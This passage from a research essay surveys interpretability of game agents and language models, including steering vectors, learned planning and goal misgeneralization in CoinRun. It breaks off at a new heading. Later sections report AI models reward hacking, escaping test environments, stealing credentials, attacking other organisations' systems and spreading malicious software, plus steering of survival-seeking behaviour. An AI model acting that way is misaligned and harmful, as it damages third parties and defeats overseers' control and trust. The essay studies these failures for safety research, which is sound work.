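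In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect whether it moves the knight. The researchers expected to find that information at h4, the third move's destination.

They tested this with activation patching, the kind of causal intervention that pastes activations from one run into another. For each puzzle they made a second board with one small change, such as an extra piece, that greatly altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations at one square from the altered board into a run on the original. They measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, which for a probability p are

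log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Changing the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison excluded the first and third moves' destinations and the altered square. Changing the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

Much of the information at h4 seems to reach g6 through one attention head, L12H12, the twelfth in layer 12. In any position this head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each controlling how much information one square draws from another. Zeroing the single entry that carries information from the third move's destination to the first's lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing all the other 4,095 entries had a much smaller effect.

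Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of its destination square. In the rook example, this should hide what the rook would attack from h4 without hiding the move itself. On puzzles with longer lines, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece had little effect. This is the study's best evidence that Leela works out consequences of the future move, because recognizing a familiar combination wouldn't obviously require information about what the rook would attack from a square it hasn't reached.

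Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network. The accuracy is high partly because every puzzle has a single best line that Leela plays correctly.

Together the results show learned planning in these positions, since Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They do not show search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and acknowledged that they had not tested whether Leela compares several lines.

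### Two lines of play

Cruz (2025) ran that test in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. Attention head L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

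This comes close to the causal test for search, because changing a later part of one candidate line moved the choice to the other. But Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the other. Leela may score each move separately, partly from a continuation it recognizes, and never compare the positions the lines lead to.

Cruz's probes also recovered some information about the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe for the seventh was much less accurate. The mechanism depended heavily on the kind of position. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the first move's square, and more when the line ended in checkmate. In some other kinds of puzzle, no single head had much effect. A general search procedure shouldn't depend so much on where the opponent recaptures. Cruz concluded that the results could not distinguish planning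 from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that never reach the board

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) raise a more serious qualification in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to see, at each layer, which move the network would choose if it stopped there. The moves from early layers were weak but sensible, and got stronger with depth. In many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. They called these "forgotten puzzles".

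They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues plus a check that Leela could play the rest of the line. They then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked, even though the network played a different move. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, L12H12 still carried information back, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

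The move Leela played was usually safer. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela preferred a quiet move with no capture or check. Leela's value function rated the position after the right move higher in 97.0% of cases. The training objective does not explain the error either, because the search that supplied Leela's training targets would have put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move.

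Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safety too strongly. They built a steering vector that made Leela give less weight to limiting the opponent's threats, and adding it near the end of the network recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation, but with the vector Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The vector may therefore work partly by making Leela favour attacking moves in general, which succeed more often in puzzles than in ordinary games.

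The finding matters for any effort to make AI systems safer by reading their plans. Jenner and colleagues had kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so the look-ahead they found always agreed with the move. Someone who found the same mechanism in a new position and predicted Leela's move from it could be wrong. In Sokoban, the interventions on whole routes reduce this gap between plan and move but don't remove it.

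In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced a similar split in move probabilities in a newer Leela network. They replaced its attention and other layers with approximations made of many separate features, each active only occasionally. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%.

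One feature detected White's own pawn on g2, on the other side of the board. Turning the feature off raised the probability of checkmate to 90.6%, about as much as removing the pawn itself. Lin and colleagues traced the hesitation to too much weight on defence. They explained only this position in such detail, but here the network was weighing patterns rather than trying each move and checking for checkmate, which would have found the answer in one step.

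They also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's two favourite moves. The overlap averaged 7.05% (features on both lists divided by features on either), or about 13 shared features out of 100. The network therefore seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel, using separate evidence for each. In one other position, the researchers found look-ahead like that in the 2024 study, so some of this evidence can concern future moves. But a large collection of learned patterns would also produce parallel assessment, and the chess results as a whole do not show search.

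### Networks chosen because they seemed to plan

None of these networks was a random choice. The Sokoban network had behaved like a planner since 2019, and Sokoban itself is a standard test of planning. Jenner and colleagues picked chess partly because people already know what look-ahead in chess should look like, and they warned that the game may favour it unusually strongly. (Whether researchers in general pick cases that suit their methods is a wider problem.)

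One clear case is enough to prove that training can produce planning, but not to estimate how often it does. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more ordinary design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they considered it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

A useful next step would be to apply the same tests to an agent that plays well but gains nothing from extra computation, in a game that doesn't require planning. Its future moves might still be easy to predict from its activations, because they are easy to predict from the board. If changing those activations also redirected its play over many steps, researchers would have to ask whether their tests for planning are too easy to pass.

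## Do methods and findings carry over to language models?

The steering vector is the clearest case of a method that went from a small agent to language models. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the same arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values without retraining. In early March he lowered this to 35% because several other vectors had failed on the maze agent. Five days later he raised it to 65%, partly because he had learned of related work.

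### From a pair of mazes to a pair of prompts

Later that year, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tried the idea on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They called the method Activation Addition. Two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", took the place of the mazes with and without cheese. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of activations, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The researchers ran the model on both prompts, recorded the residual stream before a chosen layer, and subtracted one record from the other. They then added the difference while the model read a user's prompt:

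h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the residual stream for the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the records for the two contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength.

The maze method needed one change to work on text. Maze pictures are all the same size, so each activation from one maze has a counterpart in another, but prompts differ in length. The team padded the shorter prompt with spaces and added the vector at only some of the tokens in the user's prompt, usually the first few.

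A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, applied at the best layer, raised the share of the model's continuations containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. But most single-word topics gained only 5% to 20% in relevance. The team spent about an hour trying to find a vector that made the model write French and couldn't. It also failed to make the model shout a special phrase after every mention of a goose.

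A random vector of similar size had made the maze agent's moves incoherent, but random vectors hardly affected GPT-2-XL's writing. Turner and colleagues cite the maze study to support adding vectors in the middle layers, but the wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48.

### Averages, dictionaries and neurons

Any two prompts differ in many ways besides the one the researcher wants. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (Turner was one of the researchers.) Each pair was a multiple-choice question followed by one answer letter or the other. One question asked whether the model consented to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The vector for a behaviour was

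v = average of [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

with the activations taken at the answer letter. If the matching answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, the difference between the letters themselves largely cancels out. The researchers added v at every token after the user's prompt, instead of only near its start. They used Llama 2 Chat, an assistant that had already been through reinforcement learning from human ratings.

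The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version put on the matching answer, over 50 new questions for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Making things up | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
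| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Flattering the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Except for flattery, the vectors mostly worked in both directions, unlike the cheese vector, which did little when added. A plain instruction to show the behaviour often did about as well as the vector, and sometimes much better. It raised acceptance of changes to 0.79 and the preference for immediate reward to 0.81, well above what the vector achieved. Combining the two usually did better than either alone. But these results come mostly from asking the model what it would do, and a model that agrees to a change on a questionnaire might still resist one.

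Sparse autoencoders then provided a new source of vectors. In 2024 Anthropic trained one on Claude 3 Sonnet and extracted a large number of features, some of which seemed relevant to safety. A researcher can steer with a feature without first writing suitable contrasting prompts. In a public demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing the bridge into unrelated conversations. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used both contrasting prompts and sparse autoencoder features.

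Shone and Dunlap's steering method needs no training. Each neuron in a transformer's feedforward layers adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so they treat a neuron as a steering vector that certain contexts activate. They selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates each one and what it contributes, and these neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

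### How much of this began with the maze?

Activation Addition came out of the maze project, but researchers had been doing similar vector arithmetic for years. In 2013 researchers found that if they took a network's vector for "king", subtracted "man" and added "woman", the result was close to the vector for "queen". By 2016 others had made a smile vector for pictures of faces. They had to average over equal numbers of men and women, because otherwise adding a smile also made a face look less masculine.

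Language models came next. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations as it wrote. Subramani and colleagues introduced the term "steering vector" for language models in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They kept a small version of GPT-2 fixed and searched, by gradual adjustment, for the vector z that made it most likely to produce a given sentence:

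z = the vector that maximizes Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens, z)

Here xₜ is the sentence's token at position t. Finding the vector for each sentence required a separate search. The vectors recovered their sentences almost perfectly, and arithmetic on them could change a sentence's sentiment.

Turner's team added a way to get a useful vector from two runs of the model, without a search. When the team first posted its results, one commenter considered this a variation on existing ideas, because taking a simple average is much like taking the first step of a search. Another replied that the method saved an enormous amount of data and computation. Both points are fair, and the saving matters because researchers try a method that takes seconds far more often than one that needs a separate optimization for every sentence.

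However, Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in the same year. They used probes to find attention heads that distinguished true statements from false ones, then shifted those heads' activations towards truth. They did this without a maze agent, so researchers would probably have had steering vectors that take little compute for language models at about the same time anyway. The maze work deserves more credit for prompting one influential team to try the idea than for the idea itself. It is also a weak argument for studying agents in particular, since the smile vector came from a network that had no goals.

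The maze debate over belief and desire may be more useful to people who steer language models. Subtracting the cheese vector seemed to stop the agent from registering cheese at one location. A vector that makes a language model more honest, or less concerned with survival, could likewise work by changing how the model represents its situation. If so, the vector's effect might disappear in a different situation.

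### Planning a rhyme

Evidence that findings carry over has to come from the language models themselves. In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the mechanisms inside its lightweight model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. In the first line someone sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and Haiku's second line ended in "rabbit". Haiku might have written the line one word at a time and selected a rhyme only at the end.

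To find out, the researchers approximated parts of the network with separate features and checked which ones were active at the line break, before Haiku had started the second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, Haiku wrote a line that led up to "green". This is learned planning, because the model represents a future word and uses it to choose the words before it. The example isn't evidence of search, because it doesn't show Haiku working out how each possible line would go and comparing them.

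Other studies suggest that planning of this kind is patchy. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine point out that activations can predict later words by accident, because what helps a model choose the next word may also help it choose the one after. They compared ordinary training with a version in which errors on later tokens could not change the computation at earlier ones. If models used a lot of computation specifically to prepare for later tokens, those trained the second way should perform much worse. Small models trained this way performed only slightly worse on ordinary text, though the gap grew with model size.

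In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the rhyming task on which Haiku had planned, and Gemma improvised instead. It planned on some short programming problems but not on other, similar ones. Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Those that planned could represent a coming word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a" before it. They often identified a rhyme in advance too, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead in a couplet.

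A newer technique could make such studies easier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify and change the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at any point. But such a concept is not necessarily part of a plan. To show planning, a researcher would still have to change the concept and see the words leading up to it change to fit.

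### Rhymes, boxes and checkmates

The three best-studied cases resemble one another only in outline.

| | Sokoban agent | Leela chess network | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it represents in advance | The pushes along a route | A later move in a line of play | The last word of a line |
| Where the information is | A memory laid out like the board | The later move's destination square | The line break |
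| How it affects the present choice | The route gives the direction of the next push | An attention head carries it to the first move's square | Later words draw on it through attention |
| What happens to alternatives | Routes inhibit each other until one is left | Leela seems to assess moves largely in parallel | Two rhymes are active together, and how one wins is unclear |

Leela and Haiku are both transformers, so it is unsurprising that attention moves the information in both. The Sokoban mechanism is much harder to imagine in a language model, because its filters extend a route one square at a time across a map of the board, and a sentence has no such map. The rhyme study found a planned rhyme word, but no chain of intermediate steps like the arrows in Sokoban.

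The game studies don't seem to have guided the search for planning in language models either. By Anthropic's account, its researchers set out to show that Haiku did not plan its rhymes and were surprised to find that it did. Anyone guided by the Sokoban and chess results would have expected it to plan. The tests were similar, since in each case researchers replaced the future a model represented with a different one and observed the effect on its present choice, but that kind of intervention was already standard practice.

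Work on game agents is hard to carry over to language models partly because a game agent begins with random weights, so everything it represents comes from the game and its reward. A language model has already learned from human writing before anyone rewards it for completing a task. Shone and Dunlap found that further training of an already trained model reuses functions its neurons already had. If reinforcement learning works similarly, a language model's goals may be built from concepts it learned from text, and a maze agent has no equivalent concepts.

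The language model can also write out its plan and read it back, whereas the Sokoban agent has to keep its plan in its activations. A language model's user can give it a new task in every conversation, which makes it a better place to look for a goal than the maze agent was.

### Are smaller networks easier to read?

People who recommend small agents usually assume that a smaller network is easier to understand. Chris Olah has questioned this. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger gave his own interpretation of Olah's conjecture that interpretability first falls and then rises as models get stronger. On this account, very simple models are easy to understand; anyone can read the coefficients of a linear regression. Somewhat stronger models lack the capacity for the concepts they need, so they rely on confused approximations. Better models can represent the real concepts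 and become easier to understand, until around human level. After that, their concepts stay crisp but become alien to people.

On this view, a small agent could be at the worst point of the curve, too complicated to read like a regression and too limited to have clear concepts. The evidence was thin. Olah's example was InceptionV1, which is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier, but the two also differ in design. The diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun study offers another explanation, that interpretability depends on the variety of the training data and perhaps not on size.

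Cammarata has since tested size more directly by training versions of an improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. All of them were broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that limited capacity makes concepts confused. But the test covered only one type of classifier, and an agent trained on a narrow game may differ from it in more than size.

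The numbers for language models look like the rising part of Olah's curve. In 2023 Anthropic rated neurons in a one-layer language model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not guess what it did. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata says that the exact percentage depends on where one sets the threshold. The tools and the definition of a single job also changed along with the models, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from size.

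### What makes a neuron clean?

The best argument for the new view is that earlier researchers asked which texts activate a neuron, when they should have asked what the neuron contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) take the second approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. Across the paper's samples, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

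This result is narrower than the claim that every neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still play different roles on different occasions. Getting a model to misstate a fact also usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire tried to use written descriptions of neurons to predict their activity in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than a passage that almost fits the description. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement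 could have repaired. They accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

An explanation also has to be short enough to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. On each token, Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons they tested, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and they did not switch off any neurons in the one subnetwork that every token uses.

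inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 models of different sizes. For each model the study found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed went up by a factor of about 20.

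| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Both sides can therefore be right, because each neuron in a larger model may be at least as easy to interpret as in a smaller one, while a complete account of any single prediction gets longer. Researchers have little reason to prefer a small network for studying what one neuron does, but they still have reason to if they want a complete explanation.

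A transformer could have no superposition in its neurons and still have it elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not into their neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. Steering vectors and many probes work on the residual stream, so they would still have to deal with superposition. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't check whether the Goodfire techniques work on companies' unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some of them do.

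How an agent's size affects the readability of its features is still largely a guess. To test this, someone could train CoinRun agents that vary in both size and number of training levels, then have raters judge their features without knowing which agent each came from. If Olah's conjecture holds, features should become less readable at intermediate sizes even with 100,000 training levels. If the diversity hypothesis is right, the number of levels should matter much more than size. If agents behave like Cammarata's classifiers, the smallest ones should have coarser features that are just as easy to label.

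## Do small agents give early warning?

A failure in a small agent should count as early warning only if researchers see it before it appears in deployed systems and it is specific enough to change what people look for. A looser standard would be too easy to meet, since almost any failure in a game resembles some later failure if someone describes both vaguely enough. The best candidate is goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

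### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. The coin was always at the far right, so an agent that looked for coins would have scored about as well as one that just ran to the right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues reported in the 2022 conference version that the result was consistent across ten random seeds.

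An agent that dies or gets stuck has failed in a different way, so the researchers needed a definition that separates incompetence from competent pursuit of the wrong thing. They compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a rule for choosing moves that doesn't optimize anything, and η is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but the agent's path is, on average, more probable under the goals than under the devices. Suppose the only possible goals are reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, and both are equally plausible beforehand. A path that runs past the coin might have a probability of 0.001 under the coin goal and 0.039 under the end-of-level goal, for an average of 0.02.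 If the average over devices is 0.0001, the agent counts as pursuing a goal, and that goal is 39 times as likely to be the end of the level as the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated these quantities only for artificial paths on a small grid. In CoinRun, they judged the goal from the agent's behavior.

They also trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0% to 20%. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, to about a third by one reader's estimate from the 2021 graph, and moving it more often helped further. The same reader noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. Perhaps agents trained with a few moved coins learn that running right is not enough, but don't learn to do anything better.

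An agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the basic experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A crude policy that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. They thought the trained agent might have done better only because it was better at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping at the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

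Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so it may have slightly influenced their behavior.

Varying the training levels was a less reliable fix than the 2% result suggests. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a CoinRun agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it then coped with coins anywhere in the level. But Langosco and colleagues' maze agents kept using the top-right corner as a guide until the cheese appeared across quite a large region during training. The amount of variety needed therefore differed between two games of the same kind.

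### A close look that missed it

Hilton's team had published its study of a CoinRun agent a year earlier without reporting this problem, though it had seen some of the clues. The team had noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, and had found features for both. The coin feature also responded strongly to the small square that shows the character's speed when that square was white, which meant the character was running right at full speed. In hindsight, "coin", "wall" and "running right" were hard to separate, but the team did not test what the agent would do if the coin and the wall were in different places.

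The team could have come close to the answer with its own tools. It had already edited the network to ignore buzzsaws and could have done the same for coins. If the agent had still finished levels as before, that would have suggested it didn't need to see the coin. But moving the coin is easier, settles the question, and doesn't require looking inside the network.

Another obstacle was that the team's display mostly explained the value function, but the policy chooses the moves and does not use the value estimate. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies in their own agents, with the policy learning a direction and the value function a location. Someone with a perfect explanation of the value function could therefore still have been wrong about where the agent would go.

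In 2021 Langosco, Koch and their colleagues tried Hilton's tools on the failure. They first put his team's published network into levels with a moved coin, and it ran past the coin much as their own agents did. The tools had previously attributed increases in the value estimate to the coin, but now they generally did not. No feature seemed to respond to coins in all surroundings, though several responded to coins along with buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one complete episode, the value estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than it did for the coin.

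Hilton replied that, judging by its behaviour, the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He was less happy with the interpretability experiments, partly because the two teams had used different versions of the game.

| | Hilton's team, 2020 | Langosco and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of CoinRun | The original, with speed squares in the picture | The later Procgen version, without them |
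| Network | Five convolutional layers, designed to be easier to interpret | The deeper design they also used for the maze agent |
| Training | About 2 billion steps | 200 million steps |

The 2021 experiments had therefore changed two things at once for Hilton's network, by moving the coin and leaving out the squares. The coin feature had responded to those squares, so their absence could explain some of the coin's lost credit.

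Hilton also pointed out that the researchers had used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their effects. The old coin feature might still have raised the value estimate, but too weakly to be chosen. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and measuring them on altered ones. If the coin feature did turn out to matter less, the early layers could be detecting the coin less strongly, or the later layers could be giving the detection less weight. He expected a mixture of both.

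His last criticism applied to his own study too. Researchers had labelled features by looking at the pictures that activate them most strongly, and a feature with only a small weight on coins can have coins in most of those pictures. One of his team's features had buzzsaws in every example picture, but it often responded to platforms without buzzsaws.

In a later appendix, Langosco and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from simpler maps of which pixels affect the value estimate. The end wall appears to matter more than the coin, but the coin might matter somewhat too. Interpretability did not provide this warning, and the explanation it later produced for the failure was shaky. Nanda's question of whether the 2020 techniques could have predicted the failure is still fair, but nobody used them to predict it at the time.

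Theory deserves more credit for the early warning than the small agents do. Hubinger and colleagues described the problem in 2019, and Hubinger suggested the maze experiment before anyone ran it. Many machine learning researchers could ignore the argument, but the experiments with small agents let them watch the problem occur on video.

### Language models that want the grade

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) in training could lead to broader misalignment in a language model. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied this on a large scale in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, training a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 of Anthropic's own training environments where they knew a model could cheat. The model learned to cheat. In simulated tests, it then broke out of its test environment, stole credentials, and attacked other organisations'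 systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack.

The researchers set up the opportunity to cheat, so this is not quite a natural failure, but they did not train the model to attack anyone. Anthropic also investigated four real incidents in which Claude models got into other people's systems during security exercises. The models were falsely told in their instructions that they had no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

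Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it changed its behavior only when the evidence was unambiguous. Interpretability work gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. Anthropic found no single root cause in training, so nobody can say with confidence that reward hacking produced these incidents, though Qi and colleagues consider it a plausible contributor.

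CoinRun gave useful early warning in 2021 of a pattern it shares with these cases. Two goals earn the same reward in training, ordinary tests cannot distinguish them, and a competent system turns out to have the wrong one.

The details are rather different, and in one respect nearly opposite. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the failure they found from reward hacking, in which a model scores well because the reward is wrong. Their CoinRun agent scores badly even though the reward is correct. It has also learned nothing about reward as such, and runs right whether or not that earns reward. Qi and colleagues' model pursued the grader's approval, and it appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader.

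Other small agents are closer in some ways. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing agent that hacked its reward by circling through the same targets to collect points, never finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys before opening the remaining chests, as if keys were a goal in themselves, though half of them were useless. But none of these agents could have shown that cheating on programming tests might lead to stealing passwords. The boat-racing agent, for example, had no access to passwords and no concept of a grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that treats goal misgeneralization as a close relative of reward hacking, calls the risks in large models qualitatively new, partly because these models can reason about how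 people evaluate them.

### Did it change what anyone looked for?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, provide the best evidence that it did. These researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, open with the CoinRun agent as a famous example of right outputs for wrong reasons. Their method is in effect a way to move the coin in a language model. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards some feature of the model's code, and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second set reverses the two preferences. The measure is

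grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the grader prefers the opposite)

If one copy writes code with the feature 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during reinforcement learning and before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. As a check, they measured an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

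Citing CoinRun in an introduction doesn't prove that it influenced the experiment. The other example there, a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, illustrates the same point without an agent. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier arguments about models that seek reward, and they had access to language models that openly reasoned about their graders. They might well have run the same experiment if the CoinRun work had never been done.

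Language models have provided more specific warnings than small agents. Anthropic had already studied, in a controlled setting, how models that game their training might progress to worse behaviour. Before the Mythos 5 incident, it had also reported milder recklessness in Claude Mythos Preview, which had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents more severe than what it had seen before, but not a new kind of misalignment. Developers can often detect reward hacking just by reading what the model writes. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's chain of thought.

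That is a strong case against relying on small agents for warning, but watching language models did not work very well either. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no sign of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Someone applying the lesson of CoinRun would look for such gaps by identifying conditions that had always held in a model's training and tests, then changing them. But there are thousands of such conditions, and CoinRun, which had only one coin to move, doesn't help anyone guess which of them will matter.

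Small agents do make it easier to work out what prevents a failure. Each training run by Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so they could train many agents and change one thing at a time. Researchers can also study the role of chance by repeating a run with different random seeds. One of the maze agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links such preferences to which colour channel a network happens to use to detect its target, and raises the possibility that the random seed could also affect the goals of frontier models. Repeating a frontier training run ten times to test this would hardly be practical.

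On the strict definition, CoinRun was early and gave a clear example of what to test for, but it was much better at predicting that the later failures could happen than at predicting what form they would take. A more convincing warning would include a number or condition that someone could check on a language model, such as how many training tasks must separate the intended goal from the grader's approval before the model learns the intended goal. The CoinRun results suggest that 2% might help a lot, but the maze results suggest it might not. None of these language-model studies tested either possibility.

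## The streetlight effect and false reassurance

Critics of interpretability research often conflate two complaints. The first, the streetlight effect, is that researchers choose problems they can solve over problems that matter. The second, false reassurance, is that people read a clear explanation of a network and then trust the network, or the method, more than they should. Researchers can make either mistake without the other. They may study an unimportant network but be careful to state the limits of their results, or study a very dangerous model and leave readers overconfident.

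### Easy problems and important ones

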